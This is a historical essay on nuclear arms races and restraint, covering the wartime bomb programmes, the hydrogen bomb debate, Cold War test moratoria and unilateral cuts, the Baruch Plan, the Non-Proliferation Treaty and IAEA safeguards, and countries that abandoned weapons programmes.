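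By the summer of 1942, British intelligence had some evidence that the German project was small. According to *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account from Military History Now, a source at the Norwegian plant reported that its heavy water was going to only two addresses, in Berlin and Leipzig. The article argues that sharing such reports with the Americans might have prevented the atomic age. That claim is too strong, because small shipments to research sites suggested that reactor work was still experimental but couldn't show whether Germany was enriching uranium somewhere else. Roosevelt had also already urged in March that the American programme go ahead as fast as possible.

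The British became more confident over the next year. Wellerstein's *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015) says that by the end of 1943 they had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. Many Americans still feared that it was ahead of theirs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had set up an intelligence mission called Alsos to find out how far the Germans had got.

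Alsos followed the Allied armies through Italy and France. In late November 1944, its investigators searched Weizsäcker's office in newly liberated Strasbourg and found letters and files about the German project. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* reports that Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the mission's scientists, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb. Weizsäcker's papers helped to end the concern that Einstein had expressed five years earlier, when he mentioned Weizsäcker's work.

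The British took about a year and a half after the Speer meeting to become confident that Germany wasn't building a bomb, and the Americans took almost two and a half years. Proving that a country has no bomb programme is harder than recognising one, because a single factory can reveal a programme, but ruling one out requires searching everywhere a factory might be. Officials who fear a rival will therefore tend to keep racing for some time after the rival has dropped out.

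I think Roosevelt's decision in 1941 was reasonable, though the race was largely over within months. Its main weakness was that it took little account of what would happen after an Allied success. *Are you really in a race?* argues that the project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, since a peacetime government would have struggled to justify its cost, which reached 0.4 percent of the American economy in the peak year. The decade is a guess and may be too long, because fission was no secret and the MAUD committee had warned that no country would want to be without such a weapon even after the war. But if the project brought nuclear weapons forward by even a few years, that was a drawback of guarding against a German bomb.

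### After the German threat disappeared

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who joined the project from Britain, never wanted the Allies to use the bomb. In a passage quoted by Miller (2005), in *Leaving the Manhatten Project*, he recalls thinking that the Allies needed one so that they could threaten to retaliate if Germany used its own. (This assumed that Hitler would respond to threats, which is doubtful for a dictator facing certain defeat.)

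Rotblat's confidence in this reason weakened before the news from Strasbourg. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves remarking over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Rotblat also reasoned that if the Americans were taking so long, with all their resources, the Germans were unlikely to be first. He stayed because he couldn't rule out a German shortcut, according to an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its project, he asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

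Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Rotblat gives several reasons why others stayed. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Most, he says, were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

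His departure could not influence them. Security officers had compiled a file that falsely accused him of planning to give the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. He showed that the file was worthless, but the officers still insisted that he not discuss his reasons for leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

Szilárd stayed and tried to limit the bomb's use. In July 1945 he organised a petition, signed by 70 scientists, which asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender. The Franck Report, written by a group of scientists in Chicago, had already opposed a surprise attack on Japan. But CERN Courier notes that Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago part of the project, and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, advised immediate military use.

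Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested its first bomb ten weeks later and bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August, killing at least 150,000 people. Japan had never had a serious bomb programme, so after Germany's surrender nobody could justify the project as a race. It continued partly because officials had already spent almost all of its large budget and the weapon was nearly ready. Supporters also had a new argument that didn't depend on Germany, which was that the bomb would shorten the war.

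Einstein later said several times that he wouldn't have lifted a finger if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb. His letter probably mattered less than he feared, since large-scale American work began only after the British report two years later. But his regret shows that he had supported the work only because of the German threat.

### The fear that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere

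For most of the project, the scientists worried mainly about who would have the bomb. But at a 1942 meeting in Berkeley, California, Teller suggested that it might ignite the atmosphere and kill its makers too. An atomic bomb would be hot enough to start some fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. Teller wondered whether nitrogen nuclei in the air would fuse and heat the air around them, spreading the reaction through the whole atmosphere.

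Oppenheimer was alarmed and travelled to Michigan to tell Compton. Meanwhile the physicist Hans Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction incredibly unlikely, as he told Horgan (2023), in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a fuller calculation in a 1946 report. Its main steps were:

1. Fusion in hot air releases energy, but the air's electrons also radiate energy away. The reaction can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than the air loses it.
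2. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse at such temperatures, so the three physicists chose values that would make the reaction as dangerous as possible.
3. Even with these values, the losses were always greater than the gains. The ratio was lowest, at about 1.6, at roughly 100 billion degrees.
4. Heating enough air to that temperature would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium. The first bombs each fissioned about a kilogram.

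The physicists concluded that the reaction couldn't reasonably be expected to spread, but they recommended more research because their argument was complicated and lacked good experimental data. Horgan reproduces a comment by the historian Alex Wellerstein, who thinks Bethe later played down how much concern there had been in 1945. Physicists repeated the analysis in 1951 and in the 1970s and reached the same conclusion.

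Compton gave a more dramatic version in a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. He reportedly decided the project should go ahead only if the chance of ignition was below three in a million, and said the calculations had put it slightly lower.

There are good reasons to doubt that any such calculation existed. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that the physicists' report contains no probability and no basis for deriving one. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had probably made the figure up, and that it was far too high. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* questions how much of the interview took place, because many of the quotations closely match Compton's 1956 memoir. But Compton never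 corrected the article, Kent notes, so he may well have considered three in a million an acceptable risk.

Compton's limit on ignition risk would have been very strict for a race against Hitler. Suppose the project reduced the chance of a German nuclear victory by one percentage point, and such a victory would have been a tenth as bad as the end of humanity. An ignition risk of up to one in a thousand, more than 300 times Compton's limit, would then have been worth taking.

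Hitler heard about the same danger. Speer wrote in his memoirs that Heisenberg couldn't assure him that a chain reaction would stop, and that Hitler disliked the idea of turning the earth into a "glowing star". *Are you really in a race?* counts this among Germany's reasons for not building a bomb, but Nautilus rejects that explanation and cites the scientists' doubts about finishing in time. The dates favor Nautilus's account, because the German army had cut its support six months before Heisenberg met Speer.

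The timing of the American test also weakens Compton's reasoning. When the physicists first discussed ignition in 1942, the alternative to taking the risk might have been a German bomb. By the time they tested their own bomb in July 1945, Hitler was dead and the Allies occupied Germany, so Nazi slavery was no longer the alternative.

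## What happened when one nuclear power held back

After Germany's defeat, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. For the next four decades, American and Soviet leaders had to guess how the other side would respond if they held back. In the most important case, the United States considered restraint and rejected it, so how the Soviet Union would have responded is partly conjecture. Archives and memoirs have since revealed much about Soviet plans, however.

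### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to set off fusion, and designers can make it more and more powerful by adding cheap fuel. Teller had worked on the idea, known as the Super, since 1942. After the Soviet test, he called for an all-out effort to build one. So did Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme.

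The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, which met on October 29 and 30, 1949. The committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). It expected the bomb to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, and said it would devastate hundreds of square miles and kill enormous numbers of civilians. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to develop it.

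Herbert York, a physicist who had run an American weapons laboratory, notes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the Super was the only nuclear weapon the committee opposed. He points out that its report supported making more atomic bombs, adapting them for the battlefield, and researching boosting, in which a little fusion makes an atomic bomb more efficient.

The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the Super. They accepted that the Soviet Union might build one, but argued that an American programme wouldn't deter it from doing so. They also argued that if the Soviets used such a weapon, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its many atomic bombs as with a Super.

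The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed a mutual pledge:

1. The president would tell the world that the United States thought it wrong to begin developing the Super.
2. He would invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop or build such weapons.
3. The pledge could work without inspectors. A country close to having the weapon would need to test it, and other countries could probably detect the test from outside.
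4. If a country broke the pledge, the United States would still have its atomic bombs for retaliation.

The third step relied on the committee's finding that nobody could be confident in a design without a full test. American instruments had also just detected the unannounced Soviet atomic test. But the pledge would have needed a rule to distinguish tests of the Super from tests of boosted bombs, since both involve fusion. A limit on the size of the explosion might have worked, though it could still have led to disputes over large boosted bombs.

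### Truman's decision

The five commissioners split three to two against a crash programme. On November 19 President Truman asked three officials for advice. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, opposed the Super, and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson wanted it. Secretary of State Dean Acheson talked to Oppenheimer but couldn't see why American restraint would lead Stalin to hold back.

McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, reconstructed Truman's decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb in The New York Review of Books in 1982. The military chiefs told Truman that it would be intolerable for only the Soviet Union to have the weapon, and that an American decision not to build it wouldn't stop others. Truman found this persuasive before his three advisers had reported. In a seven-minute meeting on January 31, 1950, he asked them, "Can the Russians do it?" They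 agreed that the Russians could, and he decided to go ahead. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the two options he had but should have had a third. The United States could have turned Fermi and Rabi's idea into a proposed ban on thermonuclear tests, which each side could have checked from its own territory. Theoretical research could have continued. Bundy found no sign that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to develop their proposal, or that Acheson ever studied it. Secrecy kept the number of participants small, and Truman wanted to decide before a public debate could begin.

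In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had briefed Roosevelt on the atomic bomb in 1941, tried to revive the idea by urging Acheson to postpone the first test of a hydrogen bomb. He argued that a test ban could prevent the weapon from being developed only if nobody had tested one yet. But the programme had too much momentum by then, and nobody asked Truman for a delay on those grounds. Two years later, Oppenheimer's support for postponing the test was among the accusations against him at a hearing on whether he was a security risk, according to *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990).

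### What the Soviet Union was already doing

A public American renunciation of the hydrogen bomb in late 1949 would have come too late to prevent a Soviet programme. German Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* draws on Russian archives that few historians can use. In March 1948 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and spied for the Soviet Union, gave a Soviet agent in London a detailed description of Teller's design. Soviet leaders took it as evidence that the Americans might be making major advances. On June 10 the Soviet government ordered research on a hydrogen bomb, more than 16 months before Oppenheimer's committee met.

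The Federation of American Scientists blames Teller for the Soviet weapon, arguing that the Soviet Union built its own bomb because it heard of his project. Fuchs's role gives that view some support. But in 1948 the American project was mostly calculations, so to avoid alarming Stalin, the United States would have had to stop theoretical research and convince him that it had.

Truman's announcement may have made the Soviet effort more urgent. Goncharov reports in *The Race Accelerates* that within four days a committee in Moscow discussed how to speed up the work. On February 26 the government approved developing two designs. One, the Tube, resembled Teller's Super. The other, the Layer Cake, was Andrei Sakharov's idea and placed alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel around an atomic bomb.

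An older *Research note* in *International Security* observed that Soviet writers hadn't named Truman's decision as a stimulus. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, which drew on more archival evidence, concluded that the decision did make Soviet work more urgent, as did later American tests. Either way, the Soviet programme already existed, and its scientists had their own reasons to pursue it. In July 1950 they considered a very powerful atomic bomb as an alternative, but decided it couldn't replace the hydrogen bomb, which offered potentially unlimited energy.

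Meanwhile the American crash programme ran into trouble. In 1950 Fermi, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others calculated that Teller's design would probably fizzle. It also needed far more tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, than he had assumed. Making a kilogram of tritium in a reactor meant forgoing about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. In early 1951 Ulam and Teller found a solution in which radiation from an atomic explosion would compress a separate container of fusion fuel.

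| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| June 1948 | Continues theoretical work | Orders research on a hydrogen bomb |
| January–February 1950 | Truman approves the Super | The government approves two designs |
| November 1952 | Tests Mike, a two-stage device of 10 megatons, and King, an atomic bomb of half a megaton | |
| August 1953 | | Tests the Layer Cake, at about 0.4 megatons |
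| March 1954 | Tests Bravo, a two-stage device of 15 megatons | Begins to work out the two-stage design |
| November 1955 | | Tests a two-stage bomb of more than a megaton |

Strauss argued that the United States had started just in time, because the first Soviet thermonuclear test came only nine months after the American Mike test. York replies that the device the Soviets tested in 1953, the Layer Cake, was not a true superbomb, since its design couldn't produce an almost unlimited explosion. He puts the American lead at three years. But Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, note that aircraft could carry the Layer Cake, whereas Mike was an experimental device that used liquid fuel. The United States did have King, a bomb slightly more powerful than the Layer Cake.

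### Could the United States have waited?

York imagines that the United States followed Oppenheimer's advice and the Soviet Union ignored its example. In his account, American work on atomic bombs, boosting and basic theory continues. When the Soviet test of August 1953 reveals that the Soviets are using fusion, Washington starts a crash programme. If that programme takes about as long as the real one did, it produces a superbomb by April 1956. York thinks it might take a few months less, because computers had improved.

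| | First American superbomb test | First Soviet superbomb test |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In the worst case, the United States would have been about five months behind. York argues that this would hardly have mattered, because a country needs years to turn a successful test into a large arsenal, and the United States had far more atomic bombs and greater capacity to produce weapons. In the more probable case, the Soviet Union would have taken longer without an American test to show that a better design existed.

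Goncharov's evidence supports York on that last point. After the Layer Cake test, Soviet leaders ordered a larger version, which distracted designers from the two-stage approach. In January 1954 Sakharov and Yakov Zel'dovich sketched a two-stage bomb but didn't understand how to use radiation to compress the fuel. News of Bravo convinced Soviet scientists that an effective method existed, and they worked it out within weeks. But they had been looking for a two-stage design since 1952 and had already decided to abandon the Tube, so they might have found the method soon without that news.

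American tests may also have revealed technical secrets. Hirsch and Mathews argue that Soviet scientists could have learned from Mike's radioactive fallout that its fuel had been highly compressed. Hans Bethe agreed that the debris could have helped them. But Holloway concludes from the archival evidence that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from Mike. The January 1954 sketch supports his conclusion, because it still lacked the crucial idea 14 months after the test.

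The weakest part of York's argument is the assumption that Americans would have found the two-stage design on schedule. Bethe described its invention as "a series of accidents". One was the choice of device for George, a 1951 test that the United States planned in response to the Soviet atomic bomb. If the United States had renounced the Super, it might not have held that test. If the discovery had taken two years longer, the Soviet Union could have had the only superbombs until 1958. That would have been uncomfortable, but it wouldn't have made the United States defenceless.

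Sakharov was much less hopeful about the effect of American restraint. EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov* quotes his later judgement that Soviet leaders would have seen it "either as a clever feint, or as the manifestation of stupidity", and would have tried to take advantage at once in either case. He gave this opinion decades later, and had been a designer rather than a political decision-maker. But he knew the programme from the inside, had become a critic of the Soviet government and had no obvious reason to flatter American hawks. In his memoirs, quoted by FAS, he says of his colleagues' attitude at the time, "We never questioned the vital importance of the work."

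Sakharov's judgement doesn't refute York, because both of York's alternative histories already assume that the Soviets carry on. York argues that the United States could have misjudged the Soviets without giving them a decisive advantage. He would be wrong only if Soviet leaders had been both willing to exploit American restraint, as Sakharov believed, and able to gain something decisive from it. Goncharov's dates make that ability doubtful. The Soviet government had wanted a Layer Cake test by June 1952, but the test came more than a year late, even with the American programme giving the Soviets a reason to hurry.

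York's technical case is stronger than his political one. As Bundy points out, a president who had renounced the weapon and then had to announce a Soviet breakthrough would have suffered terrible political damage. York concedes that the chance of avoiding superbombs altogether was much less than even, but he thinks the chance was worth some risk because success would have been so valuable.

Fermi and Rabi's version had an advantage over the majority's, because it would have tested Soviet intentions without committing the United States for good. Stalin would probably have refused the pledge, since it would have kept the Soviet Union behind, so Truman gave up very little by starting immediately. But he would also have given up very little by asking first, because the United States had no workable design in 1950 and could have waited months for an answer while theorists kept working.

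### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

By the late 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, and the public feared radioactive fallout from tests. On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and asked the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a large series of tests, while the Americans were about to begin one, so stopping then would have set the Americans back far more than the Soviets.

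The United States didn't join at first and carried out more than 70 tests between April and the end of October. But in August, President Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year if the Soviets also stopped and negotiations began. Experts from both sides had just reported that a network of instruments could detect most tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of September and continued until early November, after the American halt had begun. Eisenhower kept the halt in place despite those tests, and all three countries then refrained from testing.

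This arrangement lasted almost three years without a treaty. Eisenhower said at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing, but it didn't. France tested its first bomb in February 1960, which gave Moscow grounds to complain that a Western ally was outside the moratorium. On August 30, 1961, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it tested a bomb two days later. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests. The largest, on October 30, had a yield of about 50 megatons and remains the most powerful human-made explosion.

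Soviet leaders had decided to resume testing weeks before they announced it. Sakharov recalls in his memoirs that Khrushchev told the weapons scientists of the decision at a meeting in July. Sakharov passed him a note saying that new tests would mainly help the United States and would endanger the negotiations. Khrushchev answered in front of everyone that he would be a jellyfish if he listened to people like Sakharov. Khrushchev wanted to show strength during the crisis over Berlin, where the wall went up in August, and his designers had new warheads to test.

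The United States restarted underground tests on September 15, two weeks after the Soviets, but it wasn't ready to resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962. The moratorium therefore gave the Soviet Union, which had prepared in secret, an advantage of several months. American forces were still much larger, so the Soviets didn't gain overall superiority. Kennedy, who was president by then, concluded that the United States should keep its laboratories and test sites ready during any future halt.

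### Kennedy's halt of 1963

Kennedy tried again on June 10, 1963. In a speech at American University in Washington, he said the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained, and added, "We will not be the first to resume." Underground tests could continue. The United States and the Soviet Union had both finished large atmospheric series in late 1962, so the United States gave up little immediate military advantage, and Kennedy could withdraw the promise if the Soviets resumed.

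The Soviet Union responded quickly. Its newspapers printed the speech in full, and on July 2 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators met in Moscow on July 15 and agreed on a text in ten days. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the treaty on August 5, eight weeks after the speech. They left out underground tests to avoid their long dispute over inspections.

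It is hard to know how much the halt itself contributed. Khrushchev had already agreed to the Moscow talks, which Kennedy announced in the same speech as the halt. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders eight months earlier. Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China, which opposed the treaty and was developing its own bomb. He had good reasons to want an agreement anyway, but Kennedy's promise made it easier for him to accept one without appearing to give in.

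### Gorbachev's halt of 1985 to 1987

Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and wanted to slow an arms race that the Soviet economy could barely support. He stopped all Soviet nuclear tests from August 6, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. He planned to stop until the end of the year, but extended the halt several times. The Soviet Union resumed testing on February 26, 1987, after almost 19 months. The United States carried out about two dozen tests during that time.

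The Reagan administration said openly that it refused to stop testing because the Soviet Union had hurried through a series of tests before its own halt, and because nobody could reliably check a ban on small underground explosions. It also wanted to keep existing weapons reliable, develop new ones and work on an X-ray laser for missile defence, all of which required tests. Better verification would have answered only one of these objections. In the summer of 1986, Gorbachev let American scientists from a private environmental group set up earthquake detectors near the main Soviet test site, but the administration still declined to stop.

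Gorbachev's offer had more effect on other Americans. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted for a one-year halt to all but the smallest tests, though it dropped the measure before a summit that October. The Soviet Union seems to have lost little, since it resumed testing within weeks of deciding to. But Soviet commanders had disliked watching the United States test alone, and Gorbachev couldn't keep asking them to accept it.

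Gorbachev tried again in October 1991 with another one-year halt. The American Congress imposed a nine-month suspension a year later, and neither the United States nor Russia has carried out a full nuclear test explosion since. By the time of this second offer, the Cold War had ended and fewer Americans thought the country needed new warheads. Kazakhstan had also closed the main Soviet test site, so the Soviet Union gave up much less by halting tests.

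### The paired cuts of 1991

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range land missiles. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to respond in kind but didn't wait for a treaty.

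Gorbachev replied eight days later. He promised to eliminate the same classes of land-based weapons, remove short-range weapons from ships and take Soviet bombers off alert. He also went further than Bush in places, and his reply included the new test halt. The two announcements covered thousands of weapons, and neither included inspections.

Both leaders had strong reasons to act even if the other didn't. After the failed coup against Gorbachev in August, American officials feared that Soviet commanders or breakaway republics might gain control of the smaller weapons. Gorbachev's government shared this concern and had already begun bringing weapons back to Russia. The United States had little use left for short-range missiles in Germany after the country reunified and the Soviet military alliance dissolved. Bush also chose to act quickly instead of negotiating a treaty because he couldn't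 know how long the Soviet government would last.

The exchange removed many weapons quickly, but it included no inspections, so neither side had a reliable way to prove what remained. Russia inherited Gorbachev's promises and made most of the cuts, but American officials have accused it of keeping some of the weapons it had said it would eliminate.

### Biological weapons after 1969

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme on November 25, 1969. He renounced the use of germs as weapons, limited research to defence and ordered the military to destroy its stocks, which it did over the next few years. His advisers thought these weapons were unpredictable and added little to nuclear deterrence. They also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

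The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, which banned developing or possessing biological weapons but provided no inspections. It then secretly expanded its programme. From the early 1970s an organisation called Biopreparat developed weapons under cover of civilian biotechnology, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

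Soviet scientists had argued that new methods of genetic engineering could produce better weapons and that their country was falling behind. Ken Alibek, a senior official of Biopreparat who later defected, wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon's announcement and assumed that the Americans had hidden their programme, although the halt was real. This is very close to Sakharov's prediction about the hydrogen bomb, except that it happened. The ban also made it easier for the Soviets to work without competition.

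American restraint didn't create the Soviet programme, which went back to the 1920s. The United States could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons, so it gave up little militarily. But the accident at Sverdlovsk shows that the secret programme was dangerous even without a war, and American restraint did nothing to reduce that danger.

### When the other side returned restraint

The table includes the hydrogen bomb for comparison, although nobody tried restraint in that case. "Cost" refers to military cost at the time.

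| Case | Could the side that held back reverse course? | Could each side see what the other did? | Cost to the side that held back | Cost to the other side of following | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Yes, with a delay | Tests yes, research no | Small, in York's view | High: the Soviets would have stayed behind | Not tried |
| Soviet test halt, 1958 | Yes | Large tests yes, small underground ones no | Low after a completed series | High until the Americans had finished theirs | Followed after seven months; lasted until 1961 |
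| Kennedy's atmospheric halt, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Low | Low | Treaty within eight weeks |
| Gorbachev's test halt, 1985–87 | Yes | Mostly | Moderate, and rising with time | High for American weapons plans | Not returned |
| Bush's cuts, 1991 | Only partly, since it destroyed weapons | Partly | Low | Low | Returned in eight days |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Yes, with a delay | No | Low | High in the view of Soviet weapons scientists | Public promise, secret expansion |

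A country can hold back first more easily when the step is reversible and requires little sacrifice, but its rival may still not follow. Gorbachev's 1985 halt was easy to reverse, and Nixon gave up little by his decision, yet neither rival followed. In the successes of 1963 and 1991, unlike these failures, following also suited the other side. Because tests were visible, it was easier to check that both sides were observing a test halt, but Reagan didn't want one. The 1991 exchange also shows that rivals can return restraint without good verification if both badly want the same thing.

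These few cases are not a random sample. Leaders usually held back when they had little to lose, often just after finishing a series of tests, so the record contains almost no examples of a country giving up something it considered vital. Historians are also more likely to remember a dramatic exchange than a quiet gesture that a rival ignored. In 1963 and 1991, improved relations encouraged one leader to act and the other to respond, so some of the cuts might have happened whoever moved first.

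## How treaties and inspections limited nuclear weapons

Most agreements to limit nuclear weapons gave each side some way to check on the other. The United States first proposed such a system in 1946, when it had about nine atomic bombs. The paired US and Soviet cuts of 1991 had no inspectors, and neither did the ban on biological weapons.

### The failed plan of 1946

Early that year, Dean Acheson, then the second-ranking official at the State Department, chaired a committee on the control of atomic energy. Its consultants, led by David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as their physicist, doubted that inspectors alone could police rival national nuclear industries. The Acheson-Lilienthal report therefore proposed an international authority that would do the dangerous work itself. President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old adviser to several presidents, to present the idea to the United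 Nations. The speech he gave on June 14, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), describes how it would work:

1. The authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of the supply.
2. It would manage every plant that could make dangerous quantities of bomb material, and spread the plants around the world.
3. Countries could do safer work, such as running research reactors, under licence.
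4. Inspectors wouldn't have to guess what a dangerous plant was for. If anyone but the authority was running one, that was a violation.

Baruch's main addition to the Acheson-Lilienthal report was punishment for violations. The report had left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Baruch wanted swift penalties that no country could veto in the UN Security Council. He warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working.

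Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and then discuss how to check that everyone had complied. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

Each side's proposal put the risk of failure on the other side. If the American plan had collapsed halfway, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium deposits and lost time on its own bomb, while the United States would still have had its weapons. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its bombs without knowing what was happening inside the Soviet Union, a closed country. Even if the American plan had succeeded, only the Americans would have known from experience how to build a bomb.

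The two governments hardly negotiated. A Soviet diplomat told Franklin Lindsay, one of Baruch's aides, that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Lindsay concluded that even a halt to American bomb production would not lead the Soviets to accept inspections. He was judging from one conversation, but in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb.

In November 1946, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov suggested adding international inspection to the Soviet proposal, and Stalin agreed. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on their cables, gives reasons to doubt that this was a real chance for agreement. Molotov was responding to American criticism that the Soviet proposal had no controls, and a reasonable-sounding alternative would deprive the United States of political advantage. Forty years later, Gromyko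 said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

At the end of December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) attributes Stalin's opposition partly to his being close to having a bomb, but the first Soviet test was still more than two and a half years away.

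Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They add that by mid-1946 the American government had lost whatever hope it had. The evidence suggests no deal was available while Stalin was in power. A more generous American offer would have tested his intentions better, but he had already decided he needed a bomb, and no offer could have erased what the Americans knew about building one.

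### The bargain of 1968

After 1946, governments gave up on international ownership and tried to stop the weapons from spreading. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in March 1970. It now has about 190 members. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons, and every other member promised never to acquire any.

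In return, the other members got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. They also gained some assurance that their neighbours weren't building bombs, which may have mattered more, because a country that doesn't want a bomb may still build one if it thinks a neighbour is doing so. Any member can withdraw with three months' notice.

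The treaty depends on a physical bottleneck. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to produce. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Nuclear Policy 101's *Lecture 5 Part 1* (2021) traces to President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, keeps accounts of this material much as an auditor keeps track of money:

1. A country declares its nuclear material and the plants that handle it.
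2. Inspectors measure the material, seal containers and install cameras.
3. They compare what enters a plant with what leaves it and look for a shortfall. As a guide, the agency assumes that a first bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.
4. They visit often enough to have a good chance of noticing a loss before the country could turn the material into a weapon.

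This system can catch a country that diverts material from a declared plant, but it can miss a secret one. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had hidden a large enrichment programme, some of it at a site they had regularly visited. The agency then drew up a stronger agreement, which most members have accepted. It gives inspectors access to more places and lets them take environmental samples, since even a few particles of enriched uranium can reveal secret work.

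Export controls make secret plants harder to build. In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what they may sell and on what conditions. The controls slowed buyers but did not always stop them. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took enrichment designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

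The great powers also used methods that aren't in the treaty. The United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, which reduced their need for a bomb, and threatened allies that tried to build one anyway. Countries have also used force. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

### Countries that stopped

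In March 1963, President Kennedy said he feared that if efforts such as a test ban failed, there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. The actual number was six in 1970 and seven in 1975, counting Israel and India.

Historians count about 30 countries that have at least explored building nuclear weapons. Ten succeeded, and one of them, South Africa, later destroyed its bombs. The table lists some of the best-known countries that gave up.

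| Country | How far it got | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Designed a bomb and planned to make plutonium | Cost, opposition at home and hopes of American protection, by the late 1960s |
| South Korea | Ran a secret programme and tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium | American threats to the alliance in the mid-1970s |
| Taiwan | Had a suitable reactor and worked on extracting plutonium | American pressure in the 1970s and again in 1988, after an insider told the CIA |
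| Argentina and Brazil | Built rival enrichment programmes | Better relations and civilian rule; they agreed to inspect each other in 1991 |
| South Africa | Built six bombs | Fewer outside threats and the approaching end of apartheid; joined the treaty in 1991 |
| Libya | Bought enrichment equipment from Khan's network | Sanctions, exposure and talks with Britain and the United States in 2003 |

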